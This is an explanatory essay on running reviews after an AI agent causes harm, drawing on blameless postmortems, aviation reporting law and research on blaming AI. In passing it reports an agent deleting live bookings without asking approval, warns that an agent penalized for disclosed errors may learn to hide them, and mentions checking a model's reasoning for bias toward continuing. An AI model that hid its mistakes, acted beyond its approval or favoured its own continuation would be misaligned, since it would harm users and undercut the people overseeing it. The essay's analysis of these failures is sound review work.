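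Calling a review blameless doesn't make it blameless. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* describes meetings where someone has the job of reminding everyone that the meeting is blameless, and whether people believe it may depend on who is in the room. It also reports a three-month study of 12 engineers at one company, where a security engineer disabled some options in a shared software library and another team's routine update then caused an outage. The review found that the security team had no record of which versions of the library were in use. The company began tracking them, and the security team started talking to colleagues who used old versions.

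Reviewers who blamed either team would have missed that remedy. In the industry survey that the article cites, 91% of respondents saw recording fixes as the core purpose of their reviews, but the engineers in the study learned more from discussing what each team had believed about the system and what pressures it was under. The study did not compare blameless reviews with others, so it does not measure their effect on safety.

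### How aviation separates learning from punishment

Just culture protects staff from punishment in fewer cases than blamelessness does. European aviation law, in Regulation 376/2014, protects them for actions that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts. By that standard, an engineer at the booking firm who approved a vague prompt would probably be protected, but one who switched off the prompts after a clear instruction to keep them on might not be.

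Deciding whether negligence is "gross" is a judgment of blame, and knowing the outcome can distort it. Whoever makes that decision should be separate from the investigators and, where possible, should first judge the conduct without knowing how much damage it caused.

In aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation under international rules is to prevent accidents, and other authorities deal with blame and liability. American law also bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors and regulators can still act, but they have to make their own case.

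American pilots, controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports of less serious events to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A pilot therefore has a reason to report a near miss that nobody else noticed.

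In 2001 Denmark passed a law protecting aviation staff who reported their mistakes promptly and confidentially. Reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The most likely explanation is that staff had been keeping most of their mistakes quiet, since the number of mistakes would not have risen sixtyfold. The increase is strong evidence about reporting but little evidence about accidents, which are too rare for one country's yearly total to be informative.

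### When the one that erred can't be fired

An AI agent does not fear dismissal the way an engineer does, so promising it protection will not make its account more honest. The firm can usually read the agent's log without its cooperation. Training partly determines how truthfully the agent reports its mistakes, which is why OpenAI rewarded a model's confessions separately from the work they described.

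The people around the agent still have reasons to hide things. The engineer may not mention switching off a prompt, and whoever left the key in the project file may hope that nobody asks. An employee of the developer may have seen a similar deletion in testing. These people need protection much more than the agent does. The booking firm can promise not to punish its own engineer, but it can't make that promise to the developer's employee. A confidential channel run by an independent body, like NASA's, could collect reports from people at both companies.

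Protecting individuals also does not change the companies' interests. A developer that expects a lawsuit may withhold its test results even if no employee would be punished for sharing them.

Blameless reviews have a further weakness when an agent is involved. A team can write "the agent made an error" without offending anyone and feel that it has avoided blame, but the inquiry then stops as early as it would have if the team had blamed a person. Atlassian's assumption of good intentions also makes little sense for a model. Anthropic learned something important about Claude Mythos 5 by asking whether its reasoning was biased toward continuing. Reviewers should be free to ask such questions about an agent, and should then ask who could have changed its training, permissions or instructions.

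### Treating public blame as evidence

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that companies and regulators should study blame instead of trying to eliminate it. Killoran and Park reject the idea that an AI system can be morally responsible, but think people's reasons for blaming one can help locate the failure. They sort these reasons into three narratives.

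| Narrative | What people might say | Failure it suggests | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | People can't understand the system | Make it more transparent |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system has taken over decisions that people should make | Restore human oversight |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | The outcome violates a shared norm | Reconsider the rules for using the system as well as its design |

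The main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made the decisions. If the complaint were about diminished control, it would be useful to check how often those reviewers overruled the algorithm and what happened to them when they did.

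The taxonomy is less useful for diagnosing what caused a failure. After the booking failure, a guest might say the system "just did it," the engineer might say it never asked for approval, and a hotel owner might say no program should be able to delete live bookings. The kind of blame people express depends on their role as well as on what broke. Killoran and Park do not test how often a narrative points to the right cause.

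The amount of blame is an even less reliable signal. It can rise because of a bad outcome or an unrelated injustice, and failures that nobody notices attract none. According to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. If so, counting complaints would have badly underestimated the problem. Investigators can use public blame to identify possible problems, but they still need to verify each one.

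### Does blaming the AI let people off?

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, go further and defend blaming the AI itself. They ask what blame achieves between people and whether it could achieve the same things with an AI system that acts on something like beliefs and goals. They set retribution aside because they see no value in making the guilty suffer and doubt that blame can harm current AI systems. In their view, blame can still start a conversation about what was wrong, express protest against it, show solidarity with victims and lead people to change how much they rely on the one blamed.

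Several of these functions do not require the target to understand the blame. People still condemn slaveholders who died long ago, which helps the living work out and declare what they value. In the paper's example, pedestrians could likewise blame a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over other people's safety.

Blame could also change an AI's behavior, either because a human supervisor reads the complaints and reprograms it or because the system learns from them directly. Altehenger and Menges suggest that a well-programmed AI would avoid the human habit of blaming others in return. Learning directly from complaints is riskier than they acknowledge, since an agent that is penalized for mistakes it discloses may learn to hide them. A human supervisor can at least decide which complaints deserve a response.

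One objection to the example of the car is that slaveholders were responsible for what they did, whereas a company chose or tolerated the car's priorities, so pedestrians should protest against the company instead. A firm can also stop relying on a faulty agent without blaming it, as it would with a faulty lock. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming an AI may draw attention away from its designer or the company. They claim only that there is some reason to blame it, which other reasons can outweigh. They also argue that sometimes nobody else is blameworthy, and that someone may need to show support for a victim before the real culprit can be found. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue elsewhere that an AI can deserve blame, which is a separate question.

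The evidence is mixed on whether blaming an AI shields the company behind it. In the poisoned mushroom experiment, which had people rate the AI and its developers separately, those who blamed the AI more also tended to blame the developers more. But Nguyen and colleagues had mock jurors divide a fixed total of fault, and one juror put most of it on the AI and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Blaming the agent therefore seems most likely to protect a company when reviewers have a fixed total to divide or stop investigating once they have named the agent. Reviewers can avoid both, for example by letting a hotel owner say that the agent did something terrible and still asking the developer for its test results.

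### A short review procedure

The booking firm could combine these remedies in the following order. It has few staff, so it could ask an engineer from another company to carry out the fourth and fifth steps.

| Step | Distortion it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the logs, settings and instructions, and ask the developer to do the same, before interviewing anyone. | Searching only for evidence against a suspect | Reasoned proposal |
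| 2. Promise protection for honest mistakes, list the exceptions, and give disciplinary decisions to someone outside the review. | Silence caused by fear of punishment | Reporting rose in Danish aviation; untested for AI agents |
| 3. Tell reviewers at the start that they must explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. | Anger from earlier events | Lerner and colleagues tested accountability with people judging human defendants; the choice of audience is a proposal |
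| 4. Have someone who doesn't know the outcome judge the main decisions, using a mixture of failed and ordinary runs. | Outcome bias and hindsight bias | Experiments establish the biases, including among doctors; the remedy is a proposal |
| 5. Give another person the same account with a human contractor in the agent's place. | Prejudice for or against machines | Reasoned proposal |
| 6. Rate every party separately, with reasons, and divide fault only if someone must divide a loss. | Blame that moves because of the form | Researchers have compared the formats; the sequence is a proposal |
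| 7. After any finding of agent error, ask who could have prevented it, and whether they had the time and authority to do so. | Shielding companies, or blaming a person for a stop button they couldn't use in time | Arnestad and colleagues demonstrated the second problem; the remedy is a proposal |
| 8. State which failure each recommendation would prevent, then rerun the task with the change in place. | Punishment disguised as prevention | Reruns can test a technical fix; their effect on reviewers' motives is untested |
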